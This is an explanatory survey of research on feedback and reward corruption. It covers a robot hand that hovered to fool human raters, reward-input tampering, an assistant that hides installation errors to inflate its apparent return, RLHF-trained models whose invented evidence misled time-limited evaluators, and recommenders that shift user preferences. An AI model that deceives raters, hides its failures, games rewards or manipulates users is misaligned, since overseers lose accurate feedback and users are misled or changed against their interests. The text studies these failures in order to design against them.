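Armstrong and colleagues show that the counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour, so it can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one, because its own note is no evidence of what would have been there.

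That protection also makes later correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns its objective through an uninfluenceable process but ignores, when planning, the possibility that somebody will replace that process. This leaves more room for mistakes, because the agent could seek the user's guidance without resisting if she replaced the way it learns from her.

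## Human raters who see only part of what happened

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp objects by having people compare clips of its behaviour. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. It did not have to walk around its user or overwrite her correction, as the gridworld agent could.

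The raters saw a flat picture, in which a point's position depends on its sideways distance divided by its distance from the camera. A fingertip 10 cm to the side and 1 metre away therefore appears in the same spot as the edge of a ball 20 cm to the side and 2 metres away, so a hand that stops a metre short of the ball can seem to be holding it. Raters in this kind of experiment also judge quickly. The contractors who judged other simulated robots for Christiano and colleagues averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison.

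Training then reinforced the hovering, much as it would reinforce the behavior of the robot that hid toys behind the sofa. Hovering is probably also easier to learn than grasping, because the hand doesn't have to touch anything.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the raters to judge depth and see when the hand was only hovering.

In the formula for comparing clips, the rater's answer depends only on the clip, which is a sequence of the agent's observations and actions. The clip was therefore the boundary between provider and environment. The camera's view was on the agent's side of that boundary, because the robot could change what the picture showed by moving its hand. The white lines made one trick visible but did not move the boundary, and OpenAI described them only as a fix for "this particular problem".

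Christiano and colleagues dealt with another blind spot by changing the goal. They removed the penalty on large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the standard versions of their robot tasks because raters can't see torque in a film. This is reasonable if nobody minds how hard the joints work, but contact between hand and object couldn't be dropped from the grasping task in the same way, because it was the task's purpose.

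Decoupled approval, which worked well in REALab, would not have helped here. Hovering raised only its own rating, and a rater would have misjudged a clip of hovering no matter what the robot was doing while the rater judged it.

### Tampering with the input

Everitt and colleagues analyse this kind of failure as RF-input (reward function input) tampering. A reward function usually receives only an observation of the world. Its designer assumes some relationship between that observation and the features that matter for the task. An agent tampers with the input if it changes this relationship beyond the range the designer intended.

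Write $S_t$ for the state and $\Theta^O_t$ for whatever determines how the task's features show up in the observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$$

In a causal influence diagram, the path to worry about is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where the agent's action changes how things look and so changes the reward.

The example is another version of the rocks-and-diamonds world. The agent and the reward function share a view of only four squares, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. When the agent steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as it moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent can earn the maximum reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to look at the goal area.

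The definition refers to the features that matter for the task because a definition in terms of the whole state would miss most cases. A camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately shows the photograph. The robot's camera also worked correctly, but the relationship between "the hand is touching the ball" and "the picture looks like a hand touching a ball" changed. Somebody still has to specify the intended range, because an agent that turns its head also changes what the reward function receives, and designers normally allow that.

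An agent that relies on the same observations as the reward function has some reason not to tamper with them, because it needs the information to act. But if a robot steers by its own joint sensors while raters watch a video, it can corrupt the video without losing any information it needs.

### Rewards from the whole history or from the agent's beliefs

One of two remedies that Everitt and colleagues discuss is to let the reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. In the gridworld, the latest observation might be full of fake diamonds, but the history also contains the steps the agent took to put them there. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function can compare the history with that policy and give reward only while the agent follows it. For one small grid, such a function would give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops.

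A designer who could write that reward function could simply program the agent to step up, step right and stop. Designers want a reward function that recognises a finished task and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of doing it. Such a function is difficult to design when the agent can influence how the finished task looks. The robot hand's history would include every motor command, from which one could calculate where the hand was, but a person watching clips can't do that calculation in her head.

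The other remedy, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent according to what it believes about the world. An agent that plans ahead needs a predictive model, which often keeps an internal summary of everything so far, called a belief state. The reward function receives this summary instead of the latest picture. An agent that has just taped a fake diamond to its lens can predict that the diamond will move when the camera moves, so its belief state should record that no real diamond is there, in which case the agent gets no reward for the fake.

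The obstacle here is interpreting the belief state. Suppose one predictive model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If training turns one model into the other, the same reward function will start to reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account when planning may try to preserve its predictive model, as with the settings in the gridworld, but an agent that ignores them has no reason to do so. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can also earn reward by entering them.

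A belief state also contains only what the history has revealed. The gridworld agent saw the real diamond before it taped anything to the lens, and it can clear its view again, so its predictions improve if it remembers where the diamond is. But if nothing the agent will ever observe depends on whether the task got done, a model trained to predict observations would not predict any better by tracking whether it was done.

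### How a rater fills in what she can't see

Both remedies give the reward function more information than a rater has. A rater who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this guess mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training with a reward model learned from comparisons. They have in mind ordinary products, such as a chatbot that reads several web pages before it answers. A user who gives the answer a thumbs-up has not seen those pages.

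Let $\vec s$ be the full sequence of states, $G(\vec s)$ its true return, and $O(\vec s)$ the part the rater observes. She holds a belief $B(\vec s\,'\mid O(\vec s))$ about which sequence really took place, and judges by the return she expects under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B(\vec s\,'\mid O(\vec s))\,G(\vec s\,')$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything. Lang and colleagues show that when she sees only part of what happened, it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant, even with unlimited comparisons. The same holds for methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

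For each sequence, the overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the averages of these errors under a policy, $J$ for the policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent return. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $E^-$ but also a lower $J$. The rater underestimates it less, but convincing her took more effort than it was worth. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did last week and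 leaves no time to plan the next.

Their main theorem assumes that the state determines what the rater observes. It compares a policy that maximizes only the apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ with one that maximizes only the true return $J$. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so by the equation above its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$.

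### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both effects with an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. The numbers here are invented.

The assistant has to install CUDA, a package for graphics cards, and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 and produces a message. A failure is worth −2 and produces an error. If the assistant chooses to suppress error messages, a failure leaves the log empty and is worth −3, because the user doesn't know there is anything to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and also leaves the log empty.

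When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20% chance the assistant has hidden a failure and an 80% chance it never tried, so she values an empty log at $0.2\times(-3)+0.8\times 0=-0.6$.

| Policy | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the rater's feedback favours hiding errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the policy's apparent return is 1.2 higher than its true return. Training stops favouring this once she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that an empty log conceals a failure, because she then values the empty log below −2 and prefers an error message.

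Suspicion has a different effect if the log shows nothing after a success. Suppose the assistant is installing NumPy, a Python package, and the normal log reports only errors. The payoffs for success, failure and skipping are the same as before. The assistant can't hide errors, but it can switch on a verbose log, which shows everything and lowers the payoff by 1 because the user dislikes reading it. The last two columns are for a user who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% or a 50% chance that the package is installed.

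| Policy | True average return | Apparent return at 10% | Apparent return at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the normal log | 2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |

If the user is suspicious, she gets long logs she doesn't want, which is overjustification. If she is trusting, she gets an assistant that does nothing and takes the credit, which meets both definitions. She would prefer the assistant to install the package quietly, but that never looks best to her, whatever she believes, so telling raters to be more or less sceptical is not a general solution.

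Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with a range of beliefs and costs. In the CUDA example, the theory predicted exactly where the learned policy switched from hiding errors to showing them. In the NumPy example, it correctly predicted the switch from verbose logs to skipping in all but four cases.

Deception would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy the assistant was following and reasoned perfectly about it. A user who knew that her assistant always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors would take an empty log to mean that the installation had failed. But training keeps changing the policy, and nobody determines it by inspecting a neural network's weights.

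### What a model of the rater's beliefs can recover

A designer who knew what raters believed could account for those beliefs when interpreting their comparisons. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true return function the designer could then recover, given unlimited comparisons.

The comparisons reveal only the returns that the rater expects, so they can't detect a change to $G$ that leaves all those expectations the same. Suppose a message about a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and the rater thinks the two cases equally likely. Her feedback fixes their average value at 6. Both could be worth 6, or an honest success could be worth 0 and a success with errors suppressed 12, and more comparisons can't settle which is right. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors.

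Treat $B$ as a matrix that turns true returns into expected ones. The feedback then determines $G$ up to a constant and up to any $G'$ for which

$$B\,G' = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad G' \text{ is a sum of rewards for individual states}$$

Lang and colleagues call the set of such $G'$ the ambiguity. It is large enough to allow dangerous policies in their CUDA example but is zero in their NumPy example. The only change that $B$ would conceal in the NumPy example can't be written as a sum of rewards for individual states, so the feedback determines the return function, even though ordinary RLHF learns the wrong one.

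They tested this with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four reported cases, two for each example. The version that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those to luck because the theory left that case ambiguous.

Lang and colleagues also prove that when the ambiguity is zero, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But it may be hard to get the assumed beliefs nearly right, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer. They suggest modelling only what people expect about the features those people care about. When some ambiguity remains, a return function that fits the feedback perfectly can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

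It might be better to show raters more of what happened. Designers could pay for a few evaluations with full information and combine them with many cheap ones. They could also let raters question the agent about what it did, but would then need to know whether its answers reflect the information it has. Belief-based rewards raise a similar difficulty, since somebody has to translate a network's internal representation into terms a person understands.

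The model doesn't cover an assistant that tells people how things turned out. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing when they aren't. Their theory assumes that what the rater observes depends on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions. With a chatbot, much of what the rater observes is the agent's action. A few lines of text can also change the beliefs that the theory holds fixed, as the experiment with the elf on the ice showed.

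### Evaluators with three minutes or ten

People may see only part of what is in front of them because they don't have time to read it all. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested how such people's judgement changes when a language model trains on imperfect approval.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average, where a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

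The models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each. For the questions, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments, and a general one trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a couple of simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

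The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering (mostly teachers, writers, editors or students) and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had 10 minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. No participant knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, or saw the same question twice.

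| Set-up | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so an easier set of questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, the evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

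Laziness doesn't explain the results either. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs, which used to fail the first test an evaluator wrote, often passed all of the evaluator's tests after RLHF. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading.

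As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a model with correctness as the reward. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning does not by itself have this effect. They also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. Such a detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

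### Training that left out the stories

Wen and colleagues presented their result as emerging from standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

They found that the training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. In most cases, the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve little besides the quality of the argument.

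Chandna and colleagues reproduced the simulated part of the result with the original set-up. The predicted reward rose and accuracy fell a little. They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. In a further run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but again cut the stories short for the language model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

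Chandna and colleagues attribute the simulated reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but in that last run it disappeared even with the text missing, so the choice of language model or the prompts must also have mattered. They did not test these separately, and they reran only the set-up with the general reward model, not the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain those models.

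The original study's reply was that flawed rewards were part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a fair description of many raters. But the study's evaluators had the passage for three minutes, while the reward model never had it, and the 2024 paper didn't mention this difference. The control run doesn't settle the dispute because it compares a flawed reward with a perfect one, so it can't separate the effects of ordinary human weaknesses from the effects of giving the reward model no access to the story.

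The measurements of the human evaluators are still valid. These models did become more convincing when wrong, and people with the passage in front of them were fooled more often. But the experiment no longer supports an estimate of how often careful RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effect is probably much too large.

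### Mistakes that training produced

A sceptic could accept all these results but deny that any boundary has failed. Raters misjudge depth, skim long passages and write too few tests even when no machine is influencing them. On this view, the robot hand and the misleading answers result from human error, and the remedy is better raters.

The objection is correct about the source of the weakness but omits that training makes the weakness matter more often. A robot arm that moves at random will seldom line up with a ball and a camera, so raters who judge depth poorly will seldom be wrong about it. After training, the arm lines up in clip after clip, and the same raters are wrong most of the time.

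The difference shows up in the arithmetic of approval. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong ones that they accept:

$$\text{approval} = c\,a + (1-c)\,\varepsilon$$

With invented values of $c=0.5$, $a=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, approval is 60%. If $\varepsilon$ is a fixed property of the raters and $a$ also stays the same, the model can reach 70% only by raising its correctness to 75%. If the model can influence $\varepsilon$, it can also reach 70% by raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.6, without being right more often.

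To separate the mistakes people make on their own from those that come with training, we need to know what the same people would have got wrong if their approval had not trained the model. Wen and colleagues come close to measuring this. With the task-specific reward, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF, which is their own error, and 24.1 percentage points more after it. The model trained on correctness gives a better baseline because it also went through reinforcement learning. The agent with the protected reward served a similar purpose in REALab.

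However, the evaluators did not provide the feedback that trained the models, which came from reward models or from two simple tests. The experiment therefore shows that tricks learned against a stand-in for human evaluators can work on new people. It does not show what would happen if the same people supplied the feedback throughout.

Another explanation is that training on feedback removes the errors raters catch, so the errors that remain are harder to spot even if the model has learned nothing about misleading anyone. An apprentice's mistakes also get subtler as the obvious ones are corrected, but the apprentice makes fewer of them too. In this experiment correctness barely changed, so subtle errors, rather than right answers, mainly replaced the obvious errors. Training reinforced that change whether or not anything in the model represented the evaluators.

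A designer who draws the boundary at the rater's verdict can still call all of this inaccurate feedback, as with the toys behind the sofa, but the two kinds of mistake need different precautions. If raters have a fixed weakness, a designer can measure it once, before training, and correct for it. If training can exploit the weakness, the error rate measured beforehand will be too low, and somebody has to check the finished model's outputs again with more time or a better view than the raters had.

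## Users whose preferences the system can change

The evaluators who accepted wrong answers and broken programs made mistakes. But a system can also gradually change what a feedback provider wants, even when she sees everything that matters and reports it honestly.

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees next, and many learn from what the person clicks. Suppose a man who mostly watches cooking videos starts to see a few about conspiracies. He ignores most of them at first, but after a month he clicks on nearly all of them. The secure feedback assumption held because every click arrived intact. The accurate feedback assumption also held, at least for each click taken alone, because each one reflected what he wanted at the time. To keep the system's influence on him out of the feedback, a designer would have to draw the boundary through the man himself, separating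 the preferences the system should serve from the states of mind it can alter.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. A DR-MDP has one for each cognitive state $\theta$ that the person could be in, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world:

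$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t) \qquad\qquad R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The cognitive state includes anything in the user that affects how they would judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, $\theta$ stood for two settings that the agent could flip by stepping on a square. Here $\theta$ stands for the user's cognitive state, which a recommender may change just by making recommendations.

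A person in any cognitive state can judge any action, including those the agent takes when the person is in a different state. For example, a man can say today what he thinks of a future in which he happily watches conspiracy videos. Adding the person's cognitive state $\theta$ to the MDP's state would turn the DR-MDP back into an ordinary MDP, but somebody would still have to decide which $\theta$ should be used to judge each action.

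Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever a state-of-the-art reward learning method would infer from them at that moment. Hunger, a false belief about icy ground and a real change of values can therefore all look like changes in reward. Carroll and colleagues think hunger and false beliefs should not normally count as such changes, but doubt any method can reliably separate them from preferences.

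### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's main example is a recommender that can show conspiracy content to a user, Bob. He becomes a conspiracy theorist from the next step if the system shows it, and returns to his natural state if the system leaves it out. In each state, he judges the system's actions as follows.

| Bob's state of mind | Leave conspiracies out | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
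| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks lets Bob judge each action as he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. If Bob starts in his natural state, never showing him conspiracies earns $10H$. Always showing them earns $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at every later step, for a total of $100(H-2)$.

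| Horizon | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob becomes optimal when the horizon reaches three steps, which agrees with the paper's main text. A table in the appendix instead lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example. That would be true if we evaluated every step according to Bob's final state of mind, but it is wrong for real-time reward.

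A stronger objection from Bob would only lengthen the horizon at which influencing him becomes optimal. With a first reaction of −1,000 instead of −100, that horizon would be 13 steps. If the natural Bob exaggerated his objections in proportion to the horizon to prevent this, the influenced Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in response, and the escalation would never end.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that the user rejects in every state of mind. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a user in his original state of mind gives the system 5 points for leaving him alone and 0 for influencing him. In his altered state, he gives 25 and 20. In both states he prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, the system earns 15 by leaving him alone, but $0+20+25=45$ by influencing him twice and then leaving him alone. The system gains because the user gives higher scores for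 both actions in his altered state. Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same thing in both states, and nothing in the feedback establishes this.

### Holding people to their first preferences

The obvious fix is to score every step by the user's initial preferences, $\theta_0$. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system then never shows him conspiracies, no matter how long the horizon is.

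If a user starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system that optimizes for his initial preferences will show him conspiracies indefinitely. If he later loses interest and asks for something else, the system will still evaluate outcomes by his initial preferences, so it will influence him back toward conspiracies, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him in one state of mind, he will probably express the same preferences again.

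A system that serves a user's initial preferences and ignores later changes in them can also cause such changes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy, so his assistant pushes him into poetry. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, and his new preferences give it a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original preferences are still satisfied.

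### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. Several refer to what the user's preferences would have been without the system, and the paper represents the system's absence by a policy of doing nothing.

| Notion | Whose preferences judge | What influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Changes that bring higher marks later | Converts Bob at horizons of three or more |
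| Final reward | The user's at the end | Anything that makes him approve afterwards | Converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Keeping him as he was, or whatever his first preferences require | Lock-in, and Derek's unhappy life as a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Whatever those preferences favour | Can't aim at better preferences than he would have had anyway, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
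| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | None | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for one step only | Influence that pays immediately | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever that set favours | Somebody must choose the set, and serving it can still change the user |
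| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind he could reach | Only changes that all of them accept | Often allows only doing nothing |

The usual way of training language models on people's ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it.

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that the user would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it selects one that can't be improved for any state of mind without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking in one state of mind and teaching in another, but in every state of mind, including the undecided one, Taylor considers staying stuck the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage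 either career. Bob, in his natural state of mind, rates being shown any conspiracy video below doing nothing, so only doing nothing meets the requirement.

All eight objectives either permit influence that most people would object to or rule out a great deal of useful help. Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to expose failures, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users.

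### The same numbers for manipulation and growth

The disagreement between Bob's two states of mind is an example of what the paper calls normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy were optimal under all of Bob's possible reward functions, the system could follow it.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. The tired Diana rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. A nudge energises her, and the energised Diana rates being left alone −100 and a nudge +100. In that state she also wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, although she knows she won't like it then.

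Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But a rule based only on states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases the same way, so it will get at least one of them wrong. The gridworld had a similar problem, because the same MDP could describe either an agent tampering with its settings or a player legitimately using a switch.

One could reply that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Diana probably signed up for a trainer, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his view of the world. A DR-MDP cannot directly represent such preferences about being changed, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people judge the change itself might help. But they doubt that designers can collect everything relevant in an open-ended setting such as social media, where a system may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics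 at once.

This reply seems right about Bob and Diana, since a more detailed model could distinguish between them. But somebody still has to decide that signing up for a trainer counts as consent and that clicking on a video doesn't, and they can't determine that from the reward numbers.

### Shorter horizons

Based on Bob's table, a simple remedy may be to let the system look only two steps ahead. A short horizon can remove the incentive to influence users in two ways. If a form of influence takes ten steps to work, a system trained over five can't learn it. Even if the influence works sooner, its benefits may come too late to make up for the reward lost by exerting it, as with Bob.

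Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for simple cases where the user has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to cause the change once the horizon is long enough.

But some kinds of influence work best over a single step. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use it. With a longer horizon, training can account for the later loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The same change could also let a system learn ways to make people addicted, although Carroll and colleagues describe this only as a hypothetical.

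There may not be a single threshold. One of the paper's examples compares a harmless policy that earns 1 per step with an influencing policy that earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer using a 10-step horizon could remove the incentive by shortening it to 5 or lengthening it to 16, but either change might introduce another kind of influence.

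It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Although it chose only the next video, the prediction covered everything the user would watch afterwards. Each time engineers retrain such a predictor, they fit it to the results of the latest policy, and its new predictions determine the next policy. Some standard reinforcement learning methods work this way. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining would converge to the best policy for the long-term measure. Real platforms may never get close, because they change constantly and their predictions contain errors.

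### Penalising changes in preference

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) keep the long horizon but change what the system maximises. They first try to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ by a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item by another list $x_t$, and measure engagement by the dot product $u_t^{\top}x_t$.

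Nobody can observe $u_t$, so a neural network is trained on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and an assumed choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next click. A new recommender is then tested on the network instead of on real users. The recommender proposes items, the network simulates a choice, and that choice is added to the user's history before the next round.

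They then need to say which changes in preference are acceptable. Instead of listing good changes, they name some "safe shifts" that they trust to be reasonably harmless. One is no change from the initial preferences $u_0$. Another is the change that would have occurred under a recommender that shows items at random, which they call the natural preference shift. The new objective scores every item the user picks three times:

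$$\text{average of}\quad x_t^{\top}u_t \;+\; \nu_1\,x_t^{\top}u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{natural}}$$

The first term is the user's actual engagement under the new recommender. The second is how much the same item would have engaged her with her initial preferences, and the third is how much it would have engaged her after a period of random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. A recommender that greatly changes her preferences and then satisfies the new ones will score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

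They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users' preferences started near 130°. Users with preferences around 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards one of those directions. The table shows the average score over an interaction, with all three terms weighted equally. Two recommenders maximised only engagement, and the other two maximised the new objective. The totals are as published and may differ from the sums of the rows because of rounding.

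| Score according to | Engagement only, short-sighted | Engagement only, long horizon | New objective, short-sighted | New objective, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender that maximised engagement shifted users' preferences away from their initial ones and concentrated them in one region. Judged by users' initial preferences, the content it showed them came to have slightly negative value. The short-sighted version had the same effects, but they were weaker. With the new objective, users' preferences stayed much closer to both sets of safe preferences.

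The rise in the total from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last recommender was trained to maximise that total. The separate rows and the plots of users' preferences are more informative. Engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

These results relied on access to the simulated users' true dynamics. When the researchers trained both long-horizon recommenders against the learned network, the new objective still scored higher, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36. But the network estimated the second total at 7.17, a large overestimate for the recommender that changed users most, and a team with real users would have only the network's estimate.

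Choosing a baseline is the deeper difficulty. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. A random recommender is a practical substitute because it doesn't choose content strategically. But in their simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, towards the region opposite the one that engagement-driven recommenders favoured. If half the videos on a platform promoted conspiracies, a random feed would show Bob many of them, and this method would treat his resulting preferences as natural. Using his initial preferences as the baseline instead would penalise any change that came from learning. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will also discourage some changes that users would welcome.

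### Ignoring influence through a protected part of the state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to change preferences without penalising the change itself. They divide the state into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs.

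In a causal influence diagram, the worrying path runs from the agent's action through $Z$ to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts this path by giving $Z$ the values it would have had if the agent had taken some default action $\bar a$:

$$\text{ordinary objective: } U(a,\,Z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific objective: } U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

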